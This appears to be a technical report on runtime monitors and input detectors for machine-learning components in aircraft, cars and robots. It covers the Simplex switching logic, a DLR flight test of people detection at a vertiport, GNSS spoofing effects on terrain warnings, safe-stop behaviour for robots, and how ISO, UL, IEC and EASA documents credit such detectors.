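In runtime assurance, a monitor inside the system acts when it detects that a safety property is violated. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, normally flies the aircraft with a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, and switches to a simple, trusted controller when necessary. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA, describe Simplex as an emerging way to allow machine learning in safety-critical systems.

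*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching condition as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

u = u_des if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C, otherwise u = u_b

Here x is the aircraft's current state, u_des is the complex controller's command, and φ predicts the state one time step later if the aircraft executes that command. C is the set of safe states. If the predicted state lies outside C, the aircraft gets the backup's command u_b instead. C must contain only states from which the backup can still prevent harm, or the backup will take over too late.

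Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and the backup can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so C contains every state with at least that much room. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, during which the drone covers one metre. At 14 metres from the wall, the predicted distance at the next check is 13 metres, so the complex controller keeps control. At 13 metres, the predicted distance is 12 metres, so the backup brakes and the drone stops half a metre from the wall.

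The monitor, however, has only an estimate of the distance. If the estimate comes from a camera model and is 5 metres too long, the backup takes over when the drone is actually 8 metres away, and the drone hits the wall at 6 m/s. The backup brakes correctly but too late, because the switch relies on the same faulty perception as the complex controller. This is a common-cause failure. Engineers could add 5 metres to the required distance if they could prove that the error never exceeds 5 metres, but a learned model offers no such limit. If the model doesn't recognise the wall, it may output the distance to the hills behind the wall.

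Verifying the backup more carefully doesn't solve this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One is to verify the backup, the monitor and the decision logic thoroughly before flight. The other is to accept an unverified backup and calculate during flight whether its planned path is safe, so that the aircraft can always revert to the last path that passed. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) also doesn't require a backup verified in advance. Both kinds of check start from the estimated state and fail if that estimate is badly wrong.

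An input detector can help by adding a second condition, so that the complex controller keeps control only if the predicted state is safe and the detector's score is below its threshold. When the detector raises an alarm, the backup has to work without the suspect sensor, as in a car. Climbing away from a runway meets that requirement fairly well, because the aircraft can do it with inertial sensors and air pressure measurements, but landing doesn't, because the aircraft has to know where the runway is.

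Some designs have only part of this independence. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway centreline. When its monitor detects degrading performance, the system switches to a conventional controller or a different neural network. A second network may work better on a dim image, but it can't recover a centreline hidden by dirt on the lens.

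The system also needs rules for switching back to the complex controller. If it switches back as soon as the score drops, the aircraft may flip between the two controllers several times a second. If it never switches back, one false alarm disables the function for the rest of the flight.

### Watching for people below an air taxi

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flight-tested a monitor for a learned model's inputs. In their scenario, an air taxi must land at a small landing site, or vertiport, and abort the landing if anyone is standing there. An object detection network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people. A safety switch treats its results as trustworthy only if the conditions and the image pass the checks of several sub-monitors.

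| Sub-monitor | Accepts | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | 20–50 m above the ground | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| **Speed** | Up to 10 m/s | Flight controller |
| **Camera angle** | Within 10° of vertical | Flight controller |
| **Geofence** | Positions inside permitted areas | Satellite position |
| **Image** | Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges similar to the training images | Camera |

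The team used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people, at an airport in eastern Germany in October 2022. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke the ODD limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens imitated a sensor fault. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587 by hand.

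Over all the labelled images, the network found 51% of the objects, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the limits for altitude, speed and camera angle, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. The edge measure separated the taped images, which all scored 0.01 or less, from the others, which all scored at least 0.1. The tape hardly changed brightness, saturation or entropy, so a monitor without the edge measure would probably have missed the blur.

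These results suggest high diagnostic coverage because half the flights broke the ODD's limits. The published percentages imply that more than 80% of the missed mannequins were in images outside the ODD, which the monitor would have rejected. If an air taxi kept to its ODD, the altitude, speed and angle monitors would catch almost nothing, and the network would still miss about one person in eight. The image check would have to catch those misses, and the team tried it only on heavy blur.

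The test had other limitations. The mannequins stood mostly on plain concrete, and the team chose the ODD limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the test measured the quality of the accepted results, not whether the aircraft reacted safely. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, a follow-up by Torens and Gupta, adds a simulator for rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, none of which the flights covered.

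### Alerting the pilot, going around and ending a flight

In the DLR design, an alarm alerts the pilot. A warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many images it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera image and can look for people directly. This works well if the network has trouble with an image that a person finds easy. If the lens is dirty, it doesn't help a remote pilot, who sees the same blurred image, but a pilot on board can look out of the window.

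Pilots also need time to react to an alarm. An airliner on final approach typically descends at about 3.5 m/s, so at 60 metres above the runway its crew has about 17 seconds before touchdown. That is enough time to go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. Pilots train for this regularly, and it can be flown without a camera view of the runway.

A go-around still uses fuel and puts the aircraft back among other traffic. Torens and colleagues suggest that an air taxi that wrongly detects a person could land elsewhere, ask a pilot for help, or hover and look again. They warn that a false detection becomes dangerous once these options run out, and that an attacker could cause many false detections at once in several places. If fresh paint on the vertiport sets off the alarm, further attempts to land there will probably fail too, so the second attempt should be at a site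 that looks different.

A small drone with nobody on board can also be given up to protect people below. It can return to its starting point, land where it is, or cut its motors and open a parachute. Returning requires a trustworthy position, landing in place requires clear ground, and under a parachute the wind determines where the drone lands. A drone that descends by parachute from 60 metres at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind drifts 96 metres before it lands. That hardly matters over an empty field, but beside a motorway a slow landing under power may be better, even if the camera is suspect.

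### Hostile signals in satellite navigation

The DLR monitor's altitude and geofence checks are vulnerable to false satellite positioning signals. A signal that placed the drone 30 metres too high would make a flight at 10 metres appear to be at 40 metres, well inside the ODD.

Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation signals are common. Jamming drowns out the signals, and spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position or time. Neither involves machine learning, but they have produced years of data on hostile inputs to working safety systems. Detectors for cameras lack such data.

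The airline association IATA (2026) says that reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%. The number of reports depends on how willing crews are to file them. Data recorded on board, published in IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), shows a smaller increase of 43%, from 39.9 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. In late November 2026, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, listed the airspace around Ankara as the most affected.

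*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Boeing has built for this problem. It checks for seven symptoms, including a sudden shift in position, an altitude that disagrees with air pressure, a jump in the date, and too few satellites. Boeing locates each event using the aircraft's inertial position, which comes from motion sensors and doesn't depend on satellites. The monitor runs in the maintenance system, and airlines can choose whether to pass its results to the crew. By the time of the article, Boeing had received more than 1.3 million reports from over 1,000 aircraft.

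The effects often outlast the attack. Among affected Boeing 777 and 787 flights between August 2025 and January 2026, about 28% only lost the signal, and both receivers had fully recovered before landing on nearly 81% of those. Another 31% lost the signal and also had errors in position and in date or time, and both receivers had recovered before landing on only 37% of those. A backup plan that relies on the sensor working again after a few minutes is therefore unsafe after spoofing.

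Most airliners already carry a good backup to satellite navigation, an inertial system that typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour. That is accurate enough to cross a spoofed region but not to land in cloud. The difficulty is deciding when to trust it. According to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, some avionics give satellite data precedence even when the inertial and radio positions are valid, so a spoofed aircraft still navigates by the false signal.

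Spoofing also directly affects a safety mechanism, the terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and sounds a "PULL UP" warning if the ground ahead is too close. The look-ahead function takes its position straight from the satellite receiver, so a false position can trigger a warning over flat land or suppress a real one near a mountain. EASA's July bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports false warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing, some of which led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings also take priority over traffic alerts, so a false one can take the place of a real warning about another aircraft.

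CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air navigation service providers, opens with an incident from April 2024. An aircraft with permission to land was turning onto its final approach at 1,800 feet in clear weather when a ground proximity alert made the crew go around. A crew with a good view of the ground can check such an alert in seconds, but a crew in cloud has to obey it.

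Pilots can be right to obey an alert even if most alerts are false, because flying into a mountain is much worse than climbing unnecessarily. IFALPA says that if the navigation system raises an alert in cloud, a missed approach that doesn't use satellite navigation is a safe course of action. But it warns that a pilot who has had a false terrain warning may disregard a real one later.

Crew procedures are meant to limit false alarms while keeping the protection. Guidance from the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to stop mixing satellite data into the inertial position, set the aircraft clock to its internal source, and inhibit look-ahead terrain alerts at cruise altitude if their approved procedures allow it. Inhibiting the alerts adds little risk at 11,000 metres, which is above every mountain on Earth, but it becomes dangerous if the crew forgets to turn them back on before descending.

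EASA advises crews to check their position against ground-based radio aids and to compare satellite time with another clock. Before a flight into an affected area, airlines should make sure backup systems work and don't rely on satellites. IATA adds that crews should confirm their position with air traffic control before troubleshooting. Because the effects can last into the next flight, IFALPA asks pilots to record any suspected interference in the technical log so that ground staff can reset the equipment.

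### Robots that can stop

An industrial robot bolted to a factory floor has a much easier way out, because it can usually stop without endangering anyone. A protective stop is an automatic stop triggered by a safeguard, such as a light curtain that a person has crossed. (An emergency stop is the one that a person triggers by pressing a button.) Machine safety standards distinguish three ways of stopping:

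- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once.
- Category 1 brakes under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on, while the safety system checks that the robot stays still.

A robot that shares its space with people doesn't have to stop whenever someone is in the room. With speed and separation monitoring, it slows down as a person approaches and stops if the distance falls below a protective minimum. The formula, which ISO first published in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, is in essence

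S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h, which engineers usually assume is 1.6 m/s. The robot moves towards the person at speed v_r, takes time T_r to react and T_s to stop, and travels a distance B while braking. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

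For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with T_r = 0.1 s, T_s = 0.3 s, B = 0.15 m, C = 0.2 m and Z = 0.1 m, the minimum distance is 1.19 metres. If a detector had to wait for ten camera images, taken at 30 a second, before raising an alarm, T_r would grow by a third of a second and the minimum distance would rise to 2.06 metres. Engineers can plan for this delay in a factory by setting aside more floor space in advance.

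ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, expresses the required reliability of a safety function as a performance level from a to e. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours, and at level e below one per ten million. The level also depends on the control system's structure and its diagnostic coverage, which the standard divides into the same bands as IEC 61508. In a Category 3 structure, a single fault must not disable the safety function.

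The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, required level d with Category 3 by default. The third edition (ISO, 2025) sorts robots into classes with different functional safety requirements, and larger robots usually still need level d. If a learned model for detecting people near the robot makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, like the pedestrian model in the braking example, a detector would have to catch more than 99.9% of those errors to get below the limit for level d. That limit, like the ISO 26262 target, is based on hardware failure rates.

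A factory can avoid the problem by giving the safety function to a certified laser scanner, which measures distance and doesn't need to recognise people. The learned model can then make the robot slow down earlier or choose a path away from workers. If the model fails, production suffers but the scanner still stops the robot. This is the Simplex pattern with independent perception, and it works because the robot can acceptably stop for anything that comes too close.

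### When removing power is unsafe

A robot arm can drop a heavy part when the power goes off. The brakes in its joints normally engage without power, but they hold only the arm. A vacuum gripper loses suction and an electromagnet releases the part, unless a reserve supply or a mechanical lock holds it. After an alarm about its camera input, such a robot should hold still with the power on, or set the part down if it can do so without the camera. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds an explicit requirement on lifting capability, which earlier editions had left unstated, apparently without causing problems.

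Surgical robots hold instruments inside a patient, so an instrument may sag into tissue if the motors switch off, and the patient may move against it if the brakes lock. The usual first step is to hold the instrument still and tell the surgeon. Staff can then withdraw it by hand. Whether a gripper should open depends on what it holds, because one clamping a bleeding vessel has to stay closed. An alarm about the camera is especially awkward because the surgeon steers by the same picture. If the picture freezes while an instrument moves at 20 mm/s, the tip travels a centimetre in half a second, so the robot should stop following the surgeon's hands until the picture is live again.

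Walking robots have no passive safe state when upright, because they stay up only while their motors constantly correct their balance. If the joints lock, a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a pole and its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). If the joints go limp, it collapses where it stands. A protective stop that cuts the power can therefore injure the person whose approach triggered it.

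A better reaction is to keep the power on and have the robot stand still, step back, or crouch until it rests stably on the floor, where it can switch off safely. On level ground, it can do most of this with only its joint and motion sensors, so it has a workable backup if the alarm is about its camera. On stairs, the robot needs to see where to put its feet, so the backup may depend on the suspect camera. One solution is to allow the robot on stairs only if it has a second way of sensing them.

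Safety rules are not yet adapted to these machines. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without power. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, a trade press article, notes that companies using humanoid robots currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

The main attempt to close the gap is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that actively control their balance, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which experts can still change substantially. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group. That schedule suggests publication around mid-2028. A parallel European project started in January 2026. Its scope,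 as given in DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, excludes extreme climates, explosive surroundings and dangerous loads such as molten metal. The draft also applies only to industrial environments, so it won't settle what a humanoid robot should do after an alarm in a hospital or a home.

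## What standards and regulators accept

An engineer who wants credit for a detector has to convince an assessor or a regulator, who will judge the claim against published standards. None of the main standards gives a coverage figure for detecting out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs, though some allow a manufacturer to argue from its own tests. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has published more specific but non-binding guidance on such detectors.

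### Hardware faults and performance limits in cars

The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles. The standard is voluntary, but carmakers treat it as the state of the art and usually write it into contracts with suppliers. Anyone who adds a safety mechanism has to specify what it detects, how quickly, and how the car then reaches a safe state.

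An annex to Part 5 of ISO 26262, on hardware, rates the coverage of common sensor checks. Checking that a reading is within its valid range is rated low (60%), a plausibility check medium (90%), and comparing two correlated sensors high (99%). For the braking camera, an engineer could start from these ratings when claiming coverage of stuck rows or a black picture, then confirm the figure by fault injection. The annex has no entry for a score of how unusual a scene looks. Part 6, on software, recommends plausibility checks and external monitoring but gives no percentages for them. ISO 26262 requires little on security beyond communication between a company's safety and cybersecurity teams.

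ISO 21448, a voluntary standard published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies. Its remedies include improving the sensors or the model, restricting the function in conditions it handles badly, and handing control back to the driver. The last two work only if something recognises those conditions, and a detector might do that.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum collision rate, derives test targets from it and argues that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard has no coverage bands, so a detector counts only as far as it lowers that risk. In the earlier example with clear daylight and low sun, the relevant result would be the 0.00018 dangerous errors per hour that remain, not the share of errors caught in either condition. Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, which uses feasibility ratings.

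### The AI specification for road vehicles

Neither standard covers learned models in much detail. To fill the gap, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in 2024. ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard, but must convert it into one or withdraw it within six years. Following ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary.

The contents list in the free preview of ISO/PAS 8800 includes clauses on safety requirements, training data, testing and safety analysis. A runtime monitor would fit best under "technical safety measures", in the clause on operation. Another part covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. No heading in the clauses on design, testing and operation mentions attacks. In its white paper on motor control, Fraunhofer IKS combines ISO/PAS 8800 with other standards in a single lifecycle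 that includes monitoring at several levels.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of the requirements and applies them to an example. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York, and BSI, the British standards body, published it. The paper is commentary and adds no requirements of its own.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to take sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI errors and to argue that the combination of measures they chose is effective. If the AI system meets its requirements only for some inputs, they must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding vehicle system. ISO 26262 still covers random hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults. A detector that catches model errors can therefore support the argument under ISO/PAS 8800, but it doesn't improve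 the single-point fault metric in ISO 26262.

### BSI's stop sign example

The example is a model that finds traffic signs in camera images. Hawkins begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and works back to the probability of missing a single sign. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passed 500 stop signs in that distance (both figures invented), the model could miss no more than 0.2% of them. Hawkins then sets three requirements for the model:

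- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.
- It must avoid reporting a stop sign that isn't there in more than 99% of images.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h and 30 images a second, the car takes about 173 images over the last 80 metres. A model that misses the stop sign in about nine of them on every approach meets the first requirement, and the misses are probably harmless if they are scattered. But a model that detects 19 of every 20 signs in all their images, and the other sign in none, also reaches 95%, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. Hawkins leaves the system architect to specify how many detections the car needs per sign. SMIRK's limit on misses in five consecutive images addresses the same problem more directly.

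Hawkins combines the three requirements into a target of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model must reach this target across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These levels give 1,728 combinations, though some can't occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, so if the images were spread evenly, there would be less than one for each kind of sign in each combination. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images and has people who didn't develop the model prepare the verification data.

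The example also includes a simple input detector. Software may reject an image for low light, heavy noise or dead pixels before it reaches the model, and a rejection could trigger a safe state in the vehicle. Hawkins gives no target for how many bad images this check must catch or how many good ones it may reject, and doesn't analyse attacks.

The verification results could supply a threshold for such a check. In Hawkins' example, the chosen model meets its target up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test scale. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm above 0.5, or above 0.4 if its haze estimate can be wrong by 0.1. The justification would be that nobody has shown the model to work in thicker haze. This is easier to defend than a claim that the monitor detects all unusual images.

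### An argued safety case for driverless vehicles

UL 4600, a voluntary standard from the US standards organisation UL, covers autonomous vehicles that operate without a human driver. Its third edition dates from 2023, and its main author was Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise collision. A manufacturer that follows it has to write a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is sound and complete. The safety case has to address a list of topics, including perception failures, departures from the ODD and common causes of failure. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a technology or set an acceptable level of risk.

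A developer can therefore claim credit for a detector to the extent that the evidence supports it. In the earlier example, the claim was that a detector caught 290 of 300 misses in low sun. If the misses were independent, this result supports a detection rate of at least 94% with 95% confidence. The safety case would also have to show that the test misses resemble those on the road, that the alarms come early enough, and that the car's reaction is safe.

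UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety argument still holds in service. One indicator for this detector could be the share of low-sun misses that trigger no alarm, measured by checking randomly chosen recordings. If that share stayed above 6%, the manufacturer would have to revise the claim.

This flexibility suits detectors better than a fixed band of 60%, 90% or 99%, but it makes the outcome depend more on the assessor. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether 300 misses from one region are enough. UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to have a security plan for attacks but leaves the technical details to security standards.

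### Industrial systems

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives numerical credit for diagnostics through its coverage bands, but only for hardware failures. Its tables of software techniques advise against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. This doesn't rule out a detector that only raises an alarm, because it doesn't correct anything. Software that fills in damaged pixels with a learned model is much closer to fault correction. If a deliberate attack is reasonably foreseeable, engineers should carry out a security threat analysis. IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

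ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. It discusses malicious inputs and the supervision of AI systems, but as a technical report it contains no requirements and gives no coverage figures. It classifies AI by how it is used, with level A1 for AI that can make automated decisions about the function of the safety-related system it is in, and level A2 for AI in such a system that can't, for example because it only supports diagnostics.

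A learned detector that records suspicious images for engineers would fit A2. A1 seems to fit better if the detector's alarm can apply or block the brakes, as in SMIRK. Calling a detector "diagnostic" therefore doesn't determine how much scrutiny it needs.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards. For Class II, they need additional methods to show that the AI has the required properties, and for Class III no adequate methods are known. A small decision tree might belong in Class I, while developers would need a stronger case to place a large neural network in Class I or II.

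ISO and IEC have been developing this work into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, but it ranks below a full international standard and is also voluntary.

### EASA's guidance on inputs outside the domain

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation software standards to a shift from requirements-based to data-based development. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. The concept paper describes its objectives as usable but not as definitive guidance. EASA can still refer to them in an individual certification project, so an applicant can't safely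 ignore them.

The paper distinguishes two sets of conditions. The operational domain (OD) applies to the whole AI-based system. The ODD applies to the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the learned model. Under the heading MOC-SA-01-3, EASA describes three ways of dealing with data outside these domains, which developers can combine:

1. Monitor whether the input is outside the constituent's ODD or the system's OD.
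2. Add functions so that the constituent still behaves as intended outside its ODD.
3. Add functions so that the system operates safely outside its OD.

("MOC" stands for means of compliance, a way of meeting one of the paper's objectives.)

Suppose a landing system has to work by day and night, but its camera model was trained only on daytime images. At night the aircraft is outside the model's operational design domain (ODD) but inside the system's operational domain (OD), so the AI/ML constituent needs a second method that works in the dark. If fog is outside both domains, the system can't perform its function in fog. EASA then expects monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe, for example by telling the pilot to go around.

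EASA notes that monitoring the limits can be fairly simple for a few sensor values but is much harder for images. For images, it suggests developers could consider an out-of-distribution detector. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. *EASA's CoDANN II*, a report with the company Daedalean, also treats out-of-distribution detection as part of the safety assessment and discusses runtime monitoring for a system that spots other aircraft.

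### Assurance levels and failure probabilities

EASA limits how critical a learned component may be. Under MOC-SA-01-1, it will at first accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at development assurance level A or B, the two highest. Equivalent limits apply to air traffic systems. EASA explains that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that some of the hardest objectives still lack means of compliance. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

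Developers also may not reduce the assurance level of items inside a constituent. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one item because an independent item backs it up, but they can't use that argument for a learned model and a learned detector in the same constituent. A conventional system outside the constituent might still take over the most critical part of the job, as a certified laser scanner can in a factory.

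EASA explains that conventional assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and don't quantify software reliability. For learned models, however, it wants performance metrics that give an empirical probability for each failure mode relevant to safety. It acknowledges in a footnote that linking machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. EASA's position is close to that of Aravantinos and Schlicht, who want to apply diagnostic coverage to neural networks.

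One approach it suggests starts with the error measured on the development data, E_in. Developers then estimate the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the model could be on new data:

E_out ≤ E_in + generalisation gap

If a model fails to find the runway in 2% of development images and the gap is at most one percentage point, the assessment would use a failure rate of 3%. Engineers then analyse how the processing after the model changes the probability of failure, and they could take credit for a monitor on the model's output at this step. If the monitor catches 60% of the errors, undetected errors remain in 1.2% of images. But the 60% is also a test result that may not hold on new data, so the calculation needs a margin there too. Assuming the monitor catches only 50% raises the undetected share to 1.5%.

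EASA warns that these error rates are averages. A 3% average could mean 20% in rain and 1.1% otherwise, if it rains a tenth of the time. EASA therefore suggests looking for parts of the ODD with high error rates and adding limits or other protection there.

It also expects evidence of independence. For example, developers who duplicate a function to make it more reliable should check that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated. The same test would be useful for a model and its detector, which may fail on the same inputs.

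EASA allows architectural changes, such as an added monitor, to make up for some missing evidence about how the model learned or how well people can understand it, but not for an incomplete safety or security assessment.

EASA also expects applicants to plan how they will monitor the system in service. They should define which data the system will record, and the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods they will use to check whether the design assumptions still hold. A detector can contribute to this monitoring even when its alarms are too slow or unreliable to use in controlling the aircraft. For example, an increase from one alarm per 100 flights to five could reveal an unexpected shift in operating conditions.

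### EASA's security objectives

Issue 02 has three objectives for the security of learned components. IS-01 requires the applicant to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. IS-02 requires a documented approach to reducing those risks, and IS-03 requires evidence that the protective measures work well enough.

For IS-01, EASA suggests considering three kinds of attack. Evasion attacks use adversarial inputs, which are changed slightly to cause large errors. Poisoning attacks alter data to change how the model behaves. In oracle attacks, an attacker sends the model carefully chosen inputs and studies its answers, often to prepare one of the other attacks.

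EASA states that no commonly recognised protection measure has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a learned component may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. These warnings are consistent with the published attacks on detectors and support putting an expiry date on any claim of resistance. They don't conflict with IS-03, because an applicant can still show that a measure works against the threats the applicant has identified. For unforeseen threats, EASA wants the system to be resilient and to fail safely and securely. A detector can't ensure this alone, because it may miss an unforeseen attack.

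### The proposed aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with means of compliance and guidance. EASA describes it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Those requirements include, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect inputs designed to make a model err.

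*Halldale's Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, quotes EASA on the contents of the proposal. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The proposal also addresses how a system behaves when it receives data from outside its intended domain. EASA would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and would not allow it to keep learning during operation. Any change to the model would have to go through a controlled update, so the tested model and its detector would stay the same between updates.

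In-service monitoring of this kind can show over months that a model is getting worse, but unlike a runtime monitor, it doesn't warn a crew about the image in front of them. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an AI system at the limits of its ODD may stop giving answers or make them up without telling the user.

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list regulations on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone traffic, among others.

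EASA has extended its concept paper in Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 according to an EASA (2026) paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. In that paper, EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. According to the EASA (2026) announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

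That last change matters for detectors because Issue 02 relies partly on alerts and procedures when an aircraft leaves its OD. If nobody is there to act on an alert, the aircraft must react automatically. Comments on the draft were due by 12 August 2026, and the proposed version was still on the EASA consultation page in early December.

### Applying the documents to the emergency brake

| Document | Role of a runtime monitor | Numerical credit for an input detector | Attackers | Binding? |
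|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 26262 (2018)** | Safety mechanism for faults | For sensor hardware faults only | Contact with the security team | No, but common in contracts |
| **ISO 21448 (2022)** | One way to reduce known weaknesses | Only through lower remaining risk | Left to ISO/SAE 21434 | No |
| **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** | Technical measure during operation | Depends on the safety argument | No heading on attacks in the main clauses | No |
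| **UL 4600 (2023)** | Part of the safety case | Whatever the evidence supports | Security plan | No |
| **IEC 61508 (2010)** | Diagnostics | For hardware failures only | Threat analysis if an attack is foreseeable | No, unless a law or contract calls for it |
| **ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024)** | Supervision of AI | None | Discusses malicious inputs | No |
| **ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft in 2025)** | Open until the final text | Open until the final text | Open until the final text | No |
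| **EASA, Issue 02 (2024)** | Detects inputs outside the domain | Through failure probabilities, without coverage bands | Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 | No, but EASA can use it in a project |
| **EASA, NPA 2025-07** | In-service monitoring, data outside the domain | Open until the final text | Open until the final text | Not yet |
| **EASA, Proposed Issue 03** | Extends the guidance to advanced automation | Open until the final text | Open until the final text | No |

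For the car travelling at 50 km/h, the engineer should divide the claim about the detector by cause. If fault injection shows that the detector catches 90% of the camera's dangerous hardware faults in time, that figure can go into the ISO 26262 hardware metrics. The 290 low-sun misses out of 300 belong in the argument under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The results of the sticker attacks go into the ISO/SAE 21434 assessment, and no percentage from them goes into the failure-rate calculation.

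The emergency brake supports a driver, so UL 4600 wouldn't normally apply to it. A driverless taxi with the same detector would need a new safety argument, because it can't switch the function off and leave the driving to a person. In a factory vehicle under IEC 61508, the detector could again be given a diagnostic coverage percentage for camera faults, but not for the model's failure to recognise people.

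On an air taxi, the detector might check images of the landing site for people. If someone the detector missed could be killed, engineers would probably assign the function one of the two highest assurance levels. Under Issue 02, EASA would not initially accept a learned model at either level, even if the detector caught every error in its tests.
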